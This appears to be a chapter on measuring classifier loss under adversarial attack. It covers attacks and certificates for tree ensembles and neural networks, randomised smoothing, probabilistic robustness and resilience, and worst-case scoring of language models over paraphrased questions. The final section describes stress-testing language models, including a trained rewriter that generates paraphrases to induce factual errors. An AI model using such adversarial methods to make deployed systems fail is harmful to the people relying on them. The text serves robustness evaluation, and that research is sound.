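The search saves time at step 2 by looking only at trees whose boxes stop the current input from moving closer to x, because changing any other tree's leaf can't help. The search normally makes 20 attempts from different random starts and keeps the best result.

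In the two-tree example, every misclassified input is above 4 and no higher than 5. The attack on the instance at 3.5 would therefore start in that range and move to just above 4, finding a misclassified input that the crude search had skipped. For the instance at 7.5, it would end at 5, which is 2.5 away and outside the attacker's limit.

Larger ensembles have many separate regions of misclassified inputs, and the leaf search can stop in one that isn't the closest to the original input. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, with 200 trees per class, the changes it found under the ‖·‖∞ norm were on average 2.07 times as large as the smallest possible. It took 0.24 seconds per image, while the exact integer program took 375 seconds. Three other attacks were slower and found changes 4 to 14 times the minimum. On the particle physics data, the leaf search matched the exact average to the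 precision reported, in 0.036 seconds instead of 52 minutes.

When the attacker's limit is fixed, a search that overestimates the smallest successful change by a factor of two can miss attacks. The smallest successful change to a digit averaged 0.014, while the changes the search found averaged 0.029. For an image with exactly these values and a limit of 0.02, an attack exists but the search doesn't find it. The resulting error rate is then too low, and the search's output doesn't show by how much. For the random forests in the same study, the search was much closer to the optimum, within 7% under the Euclidean norm on every dataset.

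### Certifying a decision tree by analysing a program

An upper bound on the loss has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. Calzavara and colleagues, in their paper on certifying decision trees, obtain one with abstract interpretation, a technique for proving that software is free of certain bugs. It runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. If the descriptions record only signs, for example, the sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could be positive, negative or zero. The result may be vague, but it always includes everything the program can do.

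Their tool, TreeCert, works in four steps:

1. It writes the tree as a program of nested if-statements and puts the program that describes the attacker in front of it.
2. It analyses the attacker's program once and derives linear inequalities that hold for every possible run.
3. For each test instance, it fills in the feature values and follows every branch of the tree that the inequalities don't rule out.
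4. It certifies the instance if every leaf it reaches has the correct label. Otherwise it counts the instance as an error.

Take the attacker with a budget of 10 from the earlier example, who can lower feature 1 by up to 1 for a cost of 5 and raise feature 2 by up to 1 for a cost of 4. Write c₁ and c₂ for the number of times the attacker uses each rule, and x₁′ and x₂′ for the features after the attack. The second step gives

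x₁ − c₁ ≤ x₁′ ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ x₂′ ≤ x₂ + c₂, 5c₁ + 4c₂ ≤ 10, c₁ ≥ 0, c₂ ≥ 0

For the instance (6, 8), the tree first tests whether feature 2 is at most 10. To exceed 10, the attacker would have to use the second rule at least three times, which costs 12, so TreeCert follows only the "yes" branch. There the tree tests whether feature 1 is at most 5. One use of the first rule is enough to make that true, so both leaves are possible. One of them has the wrong label, so TreeCert doesn't certify the instance. With a budget of 4, c₁ would have to be 0, so only the correct leaf would be possible and TreeCert would certify the instance.

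This failure to certify is correct, since the attack (5, 8) exists. But the inequalities can also allow inputs that no attacker can produce, because they omit the condition that the second rule applies only while feature 2 is at most 10. Starting from 9.5, two uses of the rule can raise the feature to at most 11, but the inequalities allow 11.5. If a tree had a threshold at 11.2 with the wrong label above it, an analysis using only these inequalities would produce a false alarm.

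The analysis must also handle a loop that could run for any number of rounds. If its description of the loop is still changing after a while, the analysis discards details to guarantee that it finishes, and one of those details may be the budget inequality. The resulting bound is still valid but can be much looser.

The inequality behind the whole method is

Lᴬ(t, D) ≤ L(t#, D)

where t is the tree and t# is an imaginary classifier that is right on certified instances and wrong on all others. The evaluator computes an ordinary loss for t#, with no attacks left to consider. This works for the error rate and for other losses that depend only on the number of mistakes.

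Calzavara and colleagues compared TreeCert's bound with the exact rate on the datasets and budgets for which they could enumerate the attacks. These are the smallest and largest budgets for each dataset:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean error | Exact error under attack | TreeCert's bound | Robust instances not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Census | 80 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
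| House | 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| House | 40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Wine | 20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Wine | 60 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The last column is the false positive rate, the fraction of robust instances that TreeCert failed to certify. It never exceeded 0.03, and the bound was never more than 0.02 above the exact error rate. On Wine at the largest budget, about 25 of 1,300 wines were false alarms.

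These bounds are very tight, and TreeCert can also handle budgets too large for enumeration. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that it remains precise there, because the budget had little effect on precision in their tests. But on House, the share of uncertified instances that were false alarms rose from 2% at the smallest budget to 8% at the largest. That trend may continue at higher budgets, where nobody has an exact value to compare with. The experiments also cover only single trees, with ensembles left for later work.

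### Bounding each part separately

Ensembles are harder to bound tightly because the attacker must fool many trees with the same input. The method that takes the least compute treats each tree separately, adding up the trees' lowest outputs to get a lower bound on the total and their highest outputs to get an upper bound. For the instance at 7.5 in the two-tree example, these bounds are −4 and 2, although the total is −1 for every value the attacker can choose.

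The interval [−4, 2] is the range an attacker could achieve by showing each tree a different input. If the second tree tested a different feature, and the attacker could change both features freely within their ranges, a single input could achieve the same result and the interval would be exact. The method therefore overstates the attacker's power most when many trees depend on the same features, as they do in ordinary forests. Splitting a feature's range tightens the interval, as it does in an exact solver.

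Neural networks allow a similar calculation, called interval bound propagation. If each input x_i of a unit lies between l_i and u_i, the weighted sum Σ w_i x_i + b is at most

b + Σ max(w_i l_i, w_i u_i)

and replacing max with min gives the lower end. A ReLU then raises any negative end to 0, and the resulting interval becomes the input to the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary predictions.

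Interval bounds can be too wide because they ignore how units depend on the same input. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let two hidden units output max(0, 2x) and max(0, x). Their intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the bound on the first minus the second is [−1, 2]. The true difference is x, which lies in [0, 1]. In a network with many layers, later intervals are computed from ones that are already too wide, and the excess can grow quickly. Developers can train a network so that its intervals stay narrow, but this usually makes it less accurate.

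Calzavara and colleagues' paper on feature partitioning separately measures two reasons why a bound can overstate the loss of a forest that votes. Their quick count assumes that changing any feature a tree tests will make that tree wrong. It also counts a tree twice if the attacker changes two of the features the tree tests. A slower version tries every combination of features and counts each tree once. For the breast cancer forest with five groups of features, the slower version raised the certified accuracy from 0.820 to 0.835, while the exact value was 0.870. Double counting therefore accounted for 0.015 of the gap, and the assumption that every affected tree goes wrong accounted for the other 0.035.

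### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for any model because, unlike interval methods, it doesn't have to follow the classifier's internal calculations. It replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed one, g, which makes many noisy copies of the input, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to g, so a developer who wants it has to deploy g, which runs f many times for each input.

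For binary features, the noise can flip each feature independently, say with probability 0.2. Suppose there are two labels, and let p be the probability that f labels a noisy copy of x correctly. How far can p fall if the attacker flips one feature?

The attack changes only how often that one feature takes each value. The feature has its original value with probability 0.8 in noisy copies of x, but only 0.2 in noisy copies of the attacked input. So every noisy copy with the original value becomes four times rarer, and every copy with the flipped value four times more common. The worst classifier for the defender is one that is correct, as far as possible, on the copies that become rarer.

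With p = 0.9, at most 0.8 of the probability can lie among the copies that become less common, and the attack shrinks that share to 0.2. The remaining 0.1 lies among the copies that become more common, and grows to 0.4. After the attack, f is still correct with probability at least 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. This is more than half, so g still gives the correct label. With p = 0.85, the same calculation gives only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so there is no certificate.

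Repeating the argument for more flips gives the smallest p that is enough:

| Features the attacker can flip | Required p |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 87.5% |
| 2 | more than 96.9% |
| 3 | more than 99.2% |

More noise makes certificates easier to obtain for a given p. If the noise flips each feature with probability 0.4, p must exceed 66.7% to certify a prediction against an attack on one feature, compared with 97.4% if the flip probability is 0.05. But noise also destroys information that f uses, which lowers p.

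The argument is exact if p is known. But computing p would mean running f on all 2^d possible noisy copies, so the evaluator estimates it from a random sample. If f is right on 9,200 of 10,000 copies, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a lower bound on p of 0.901 with 99.9% confidence. That is enough to certify the instance against one flip. There is at most a 0.1% chance of drawing a sample with so many correctly classified copies that the bound is higher than the true p.

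For this reason, the guarantee holds only with high probability. On a test set of 10,000 instances, a 0.1% risk per instance allows up to ten false certificates on average. The evaluator can reduce the risk to one in ten million per instance, which keeps the chance of any false certificate on the whole test set below 0.1%. From the same sample, the evaluator can then conclude only that p is at least 0.892, which is still enough for one flip. No finite sample can remove the risk entirely, whereas TreeCert's proofs do.

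According to *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Lee and colleagues applied smoothing to tree ensembles in 2019, against attackers who change a limited number of features. For images, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the certified changes are typically smaller than those people fail to notice, and smoothing takes substantial computation. Many images that smoothing can't certify may still be robust.

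### Reading a pair of bounds

When the lower and upper bounds are close together, they are almost as useful as the exact value. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The designers' own attack had lowered accuracy only to 96.38%, so the true value could have been anywhere within a range of about three percentage points. AutoAttack lowered it to 93.96%, which narrowed the range to 0.64 points, or 64 images out of 10,000. The proven bound hadn't changed, so most of the original gap came from the weakness of the first attack.

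When the upper and lower bounds are far apart, the gap doesn't show which one is further from the true value. In the 2026 competition, the solver's timeouts left the wide network's robust accuracy uncertain by more than 14 points. Better attacks could lower the upper bound, and better proofs could raise the lower one. There is no particular reason to expect the true accuracy to be near the midpoint.

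The exact robust accuracy is known for an older example, the breast cancer forest with three groups of features, which Calzavara and colleagues tested in 2020. It was 0.670, but the certified accuracy was 0 because the certificate missed every robust instance. An evaluator with only the certified accuracy and the clean accuracy of 0.97 would have learned almost nothing about how the forest performs under attack.

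Comparing two classifiers by their certificates alone can be just as misleading. The forest with five groups leads by 82 points in certified accuracy but by only 20 in exact robust accuracy. To show that classifier A is more robust than classifier B on the same test set, an evaluator needs A's certified accuracy to be higher than B's accuracy under attack.

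## Is the worst case the right thing to measure?

Some critics find loss under attack too pessimistic, because real attackers rarely find the most damaging change and because a single rare failure counts as much as a thousand common ones. Others find it not pessimistic enough, because it covers only the attacker's moves that the evaluator has listed and the instances in the test set.

### Attackers who use simpler means

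Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether tiny changes to images match what real attackers need. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also wait for an unaltered input that the classifier gets wrong. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes phishing pages that got past a detector after simple changes such as blurring or cropping a logo. Such changes require no knowledge of the model's internals.

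The loss under attack is still a valid upper bound for such attackers, as long as their moves belong to A(x). But it is a poor forecast of the error rate that a classifier will have in use. Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from attackers who always find the worst change, and their instances otherwise resemble the test set. The error rate is then

(1 − q) · L + q · Lᴬ

The wine tree's loss was L = 0.24 on clean inputs and Lᴬ = 0.38 under attack. If attackers send a fraction q = 0.1 of the inputs, the error rate is 0.254, much closer to the clean value. A company needs an estimate of q to plan for the cost of mistakes, but it needs Lᴬ if it wants to guarantee a limit on what attackers can achieve.

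The worst case can also count changes of prediction that are correct. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, point out that any admissions rule with a cut-off grade treats some nearly identical applicants differently. They checked a published tree ensemble near each of 2,200 test points and found 258 where a small change could alter the prediction. Near 35 of these, the training data contained both labels, so the prediction could be expected to change. Near 137, all the training labels agreed. The other 86 had no training data close enough to compare. So at least some of the 258 arise because the assumption that the correct label stays the same is false there, not because the classifier is at fault.

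Chandra and colleagues propose looking for "glitches" instead, where the prediction changes and then changes back as one feature rises. An example is a model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found one in a breast cancer model, and three oncologists confirmed that it was an anomaly. Looking for glitches is useful for debugging, but it can't replace measuring loss under attack, because an attacker needs to cross a threshold only once.

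### Counting how many versions fail

Probabilistic robustness measures how often the classifier is right on a random member of A(x). *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2018) with the formal definition. For one instance, it is

PR(x) = Pr [ h(z) = y ], for a random z in A(x)

The evaluator can average PR(x) over the test set, or choose a tolerance ρ and accept every instance for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses the idea in training, as a compromise between ordinary training, which gives accurate but brittle classifiers, and worst-case training, which the paper calls overly conservative.

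Suppose an attacker can flip any of ten named binary features, so that an instance has 1,024 versions, and every version is equally likely.

| Versions that fool the classifier | Contribution to the error rate under attack | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a tolerance of 1%, the instance in the second row passes. In the error rate under attack, it counts the same as the instance in the third row, although random noise would cause an error about 500 times as often for the third.

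Probabilistic robustness is also much easier to estimate. If the classifier is right on 3,000 random versions in a row, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all versions fool it. This works for any classifier and any number of features, without a solver.

But an attacker with a copy of the model doesn't have to choose versions at random, and can check all 1,024 in about a millisecond and submit the one that works. An attacker who can only submit versions and see the result needs about 512 attempts on average. An evaluator who tests 1,000 random versions, with repeats allowed, has a 38% chance of missing the failure. The two measures can also differ widely for trained networks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* cites a 2021 finding that adding random perturbations during training raises probabilistic robustness but leaves almost no worst-case robustness.

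The result also depends on which probabilities the evaluator assigns to the versions. If an attacker can flip up to five of 100 features, and flipping any one feature fools the classifier but flipping more than one does not, only 100 of the 79 million versions fail. When all versions are equally likely, probabilistic robustness is almost exactly 1, because about 95% of the versions have five flips. When the random changes usually flip one feature, it is close to 0. The worst case is the same for both distributions.

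Probabilistic robustness suits errors from faulty sensors and careless typing, where the evaluator can estimate the probabilities from data. It may also suit cases where an attacker gets one blind attempt. If the attacker can search, the tolerance ρ sets how many working attacks the evaluator is willing to ignore.

### Does computational hardness protect the defender?

Finding an attack is NP-hard for tree ensembles and ReLU networks, so one might conclude that the attacker has as much difficulty as the evaluator, and that attacks nobody can find do no harm.

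The attacker, however, needs to succeed on only one instance, while an evaluator who wants the exact value has to determine whether an attack exists for every instance in the test set. Suppose attacks exist for 200 of 1,000 instances, and a quick search finds an existing attack one time in twenty. An evaluator using this search would find about ten attacks and could report only that the error rate under attack is at least 0.01, when the true value is 0.2. An attacker using the same search on 300 similar files would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

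The attacker can also spend weeks on one file and share a successful attack with others, who then don't have to search. The evaluator must divide their time among all the instances and, for each robust one, rule out every attack.

NP-hardness is also too weak a guarantee for security. Cryptographers rely on problems they believe are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. The theorems about classifiers show only that some classifiers are hard to attack, so a company can't use them to tell whether its own classifier is.

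A weaker version of the argument is sound. If the best available search takes more effort than a successful attack is worth, most attackers will not bother. But this protection lasts only until somebody finds a better search, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the k-Winners-Take-All defence.

### When the worst case is not bad enough

The opposite objection is that even an exact value covers only the moves in A(x), the evaluator's list, and a real attacker can use others. A small ball around the original image leaves out the knocked-over stop sign, and an A(x) that allows malware authors only to add features leaves out the replaced Windows function.

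The measure also averages over instances, although attackers can often choose which instance to use. Suppose a malware detector has an error rate under attack of 0.05. A malware author who writes 100 programs like those in the test set can expect about five to have a version that evades the detector. If the author releases only those versions, the detector will miss all of them.

Finally, the result covers only the instances that happen to be in the test set. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, illustrate this with a small decision tree and two test sets whose points lie close together. The tree is robust on 0.7 of the first set but only 0.4 of the second. They propose a stricter property called resilience. Let N(x) be a set of inputs close to x that could have been in the test set instead. Then

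x is resilient if the classifier is robust on x and stable on every z in N(x)

"Stable" means the attacker cannot change the prediction, whether or not it is right. The definition doesn't require correct predictions on the neighbours, because nobody has labelled them.

In the four-instance example, the classifier predicted +1 for values up to 5, and the attacker could lower the value by up to 2. The instances at 7.5 and 3 were robust. If N(x) contains everything within 0.6 of x, the instance at 7.5 has a neighbour at 6.9, which the attacker can lower to 4.9. So the instance at 7.5 is not resilient, but the one at 3 is. This means 2/4 of the instances are robust and 1/4 are resilient.

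Calzavara and colleagues tested whether the choice of test set matters on real data. They trained ensembles of seven trees on three medical and biological datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. For each dataset, they made 100 new test sets by replacing every instance with a random neighbour. The attacker could change one feature by a fixed amount between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the dataset. On the diabetes data, with neighbours up to 0.04 away, the standard ensemble's robust accuracy ranged from 0.630 to 0.701, while its clean accuracy ranged from 0.688 to 0.727. Across the datasets, at the largest neighbour distances, robust accuracy typically varied by 0.04 to 0.07 and clean accuracy by 0.01 to 0.04.

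They then computed a lower bound on resilience by finding parts of the input space where no attack can change the prediction. This analysis needs only the classifier, so the evaluator can reuse its result for any test set. The analysis took seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17. To check that the bound was not just loose, they also built the unluckiest test set they could from the 100 samples. The table shows two trees of depth 5 for the breast cancer data, one trained normally and one trained with *Treant*, with neighbours up to 0.05 away.

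| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, unluckiest neighbours | Resilience, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| *Treant* | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |

The *Treant* tree is the more robust of the two on the original test set but the less resilient. Its gap of 0.148 is larger than the 0.10 that Calzavara and colleagues mention in their text. The last two columns agree, so the weakness near the test instances is real. The tree may be weak there because robust training placed the thresholds just out of the attacker's reach from the training instances, which left little margin for slightly different ones.

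For some attackers, resilience is the same as robustness with a larger limit. Suppose the attacker can move every feature by up to δ, and N(x) contains every input whose features are each within ε of those of x. Attacks on the neighbours of x can then together reach exactly the inputs within δ + ε of x. The sets of inputs reachable from nearby neighbours overlap, so if the classifier is stable on all of these sets, it must give the same prediction everywhere within δ + ε of x. An instance is therefore resilient exactly when it is robust against an attacker with the limit δ + ε. This equivalence doesn't apply to the experiments, where the attacker changed one feature but the neighbours differed in all of them.

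### How far can the test set mislead?

If the test instances are independent samples of future inputs, ordinary statistics limits how unrepresentative they can be. Each instance contributes 0 or 1 to the error rate under attack, just as it does to the clean error rate, so the same inequality applies. For n instances and a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence, a margin of

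± √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

For n = 1,000 this is about ±0.043, and for n = 10,000 about ±0.014. A margin of ±0.01 takes more than 18,000 instances.

Calzavara and colleagues tested on a fifth of the diabetes dataset's 768 instances, about 154. The margin is then ±0.11, more than the 0.07 by which robust accuracy varied between neighbouring test sets. A new sample of patients could therefore change the result more than small shifts in the existing data did.

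Sampling error adds to any uncertainty the solver leaves. In the earlier example with 200 instances, timeouts left the error rate on the test set between 0.25 and 0.35. The sampling margin for 200 instances is 0.096, so the error rate on future inputs could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.45. For the wide network in the 2026 competition, timeouts left a range of 14 percentage points, while the sampling margin for 10,000 images was only 1.4 points, so testing more images would hardly have helped.

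The margin is valid only if nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. It also doesn't cover changes in the kind of inputs that arrive, such as when attackers pick the instances that are easiest to attack.

### One budget or a whole curve

The loss under attack also depends on the budget the evaluator chooses. The standard-width network in the competition had a proven robust accuracy of 66%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both classify small colour photographs, but the attacker could change each brightness value by up to 2 for the first network and up to about 8 for the second, so the two numbers don't show which network is more robust.

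A curve of loss against budget avoids this problem. The evaluator can compute the curve from the smallest change that causes an error on each instance, as in the four-instance example.

Suppose classifier A gets one of ten instances wrong, and each of the other nine fails after a change of 0.5. Classifier B gets two wrong. Two more fail after a change of 0.2, and the remaining six fail only after a change of 2.

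| Budget | Error rate, classifier A | Error rate, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An evaluator would recommend classifier A from the result at 0.3 alone, but classifier B from the result at 0.6 alone. With the whole curve, A's developer can see that A's performance collapses at 0.5, and a buyer can read off the value for whatever attacker seems realistic. If the attacker can move an input anywhere within a ball, the evaluator can also read resilience from the curve by moving right by ε.

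Estimating the whole curve doesn't require a larger test set than estimating a single value. The ±0.043 margin for 1,000 instances holds at all budgets simultaneously, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

### The worst of several rewordings

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, have recently begun to report worst-case scores too. Here x is a question or instruction, and A(x) is x plus a handful of rewordings with the same meaning. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) uses 100 requests with ten rewordings each. Fu and Barez score a model by how often a judge prefers its answer to one from OpenAI's GPT-4, and take each request's lowest score across its versions. Their training method raised this worst-case score by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

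With about ten versions per question, it is easy to check them all and find the exact maximum loss over the list. But the list covers few of the ways a person could ask the question. A twelve-word question with four options for each word has almost 17 million versions. The maximum over the list is therefore a lower bound on the maximum loss over all rewordings with the same meaning.

The effect is large even for short lists. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on rewordings that another model had written and two automatic checks had approved. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had these scores:

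| How the evaluator scores each question | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Original wording only | 76.3% |
| Average over the wordings | 73.7% |
| Correct only if the model is right on every wording | 58.5% |
| Correct if the model is right on at least one wording | 85.7% |

The average barely differs from the original score, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would conclude that wording hardly matters. Faghih and colleagues point out that errors on some questions cancel improvements on others.

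A worst-case score is very sensitive to bad entries in A(x), because one is enough to produce an error. On TruthfulQA, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 98% of the rewordings they examined. If the other 2% all change the meaning, and each question has eight independent rewordings, about 15% of questions have at least one unfair rewording. Unfair rewordings could therefore explain part of the drop from 76.3% to 58.5%, though not every one leads to a wrong answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues required each rewording to pass a check by a second model, and the gap between best and worst remained substantial.

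Randomness can cause a similar problem. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, regardless of the wording. If the evaluator asks the question in eleven wordings, there is a 43% chance that at least one answer will be wrong. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by setting the models to always give the same answer to the same text.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) search for bad rewordings more actively in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small language model to write them, and rewarded it when a rewording kept the meaning but caused another model to answer a factual question wrongly. They then tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure if any of five rewordings caused an error.

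| Tested model, on TruthfulQA | Error rate, one rewording | Worst of five, smaller rewriter | Worst of five, larger rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.9% | 33.5% | 55.2% |

The second column is for the larger rewriter, which raised DeepSeek-R1's worst-of-five error rate by more than 20 percentage points, although the tested model and the questions stayed the same. As with attacks on images, a low error rate may only mean that the search was weak. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. If GPT-5's errors were independent, an error rate of 6.2% per rewording would give a worst-of-five rate of 27%. The measured rate was 14.6%, which suggests that the errors cluster on particular questions.

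Some studies take the worst case over the whole test set instead of for each question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) applies one type of change at a time, such as typos or extra spaces, to every question in a benchmark and reports the type that lowers the score most. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

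These figures can't exceed a worst case that chooses the change separately for each question, and may be far below it. Suppose there are three questions and three ways to phrase the instructions, and each phrasing causes an error on a different question. The worst single phrasing gives an error rate of 1/3, but choosing the worst phrasing for each question gives a rate of 1. Globerson and Roweis drew the same distinction for deleted features. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the difference matters in practice: across four models, one phrasing was rarely the worst for all examples, and the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in scores on individual examples.

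For some purposes, the best rewording is the right one to count. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives every answer option in a multiple-choice test its most favourable wording, to test whether the model knows a fact in any form. GPT-4.1's 85.7% on TruthfulQA is a similar best-case score. A researcher who wants to know what the model has learned might reasonably use that score, but a company whose customers phrase their own questions has more reason to care about the 58.5%.
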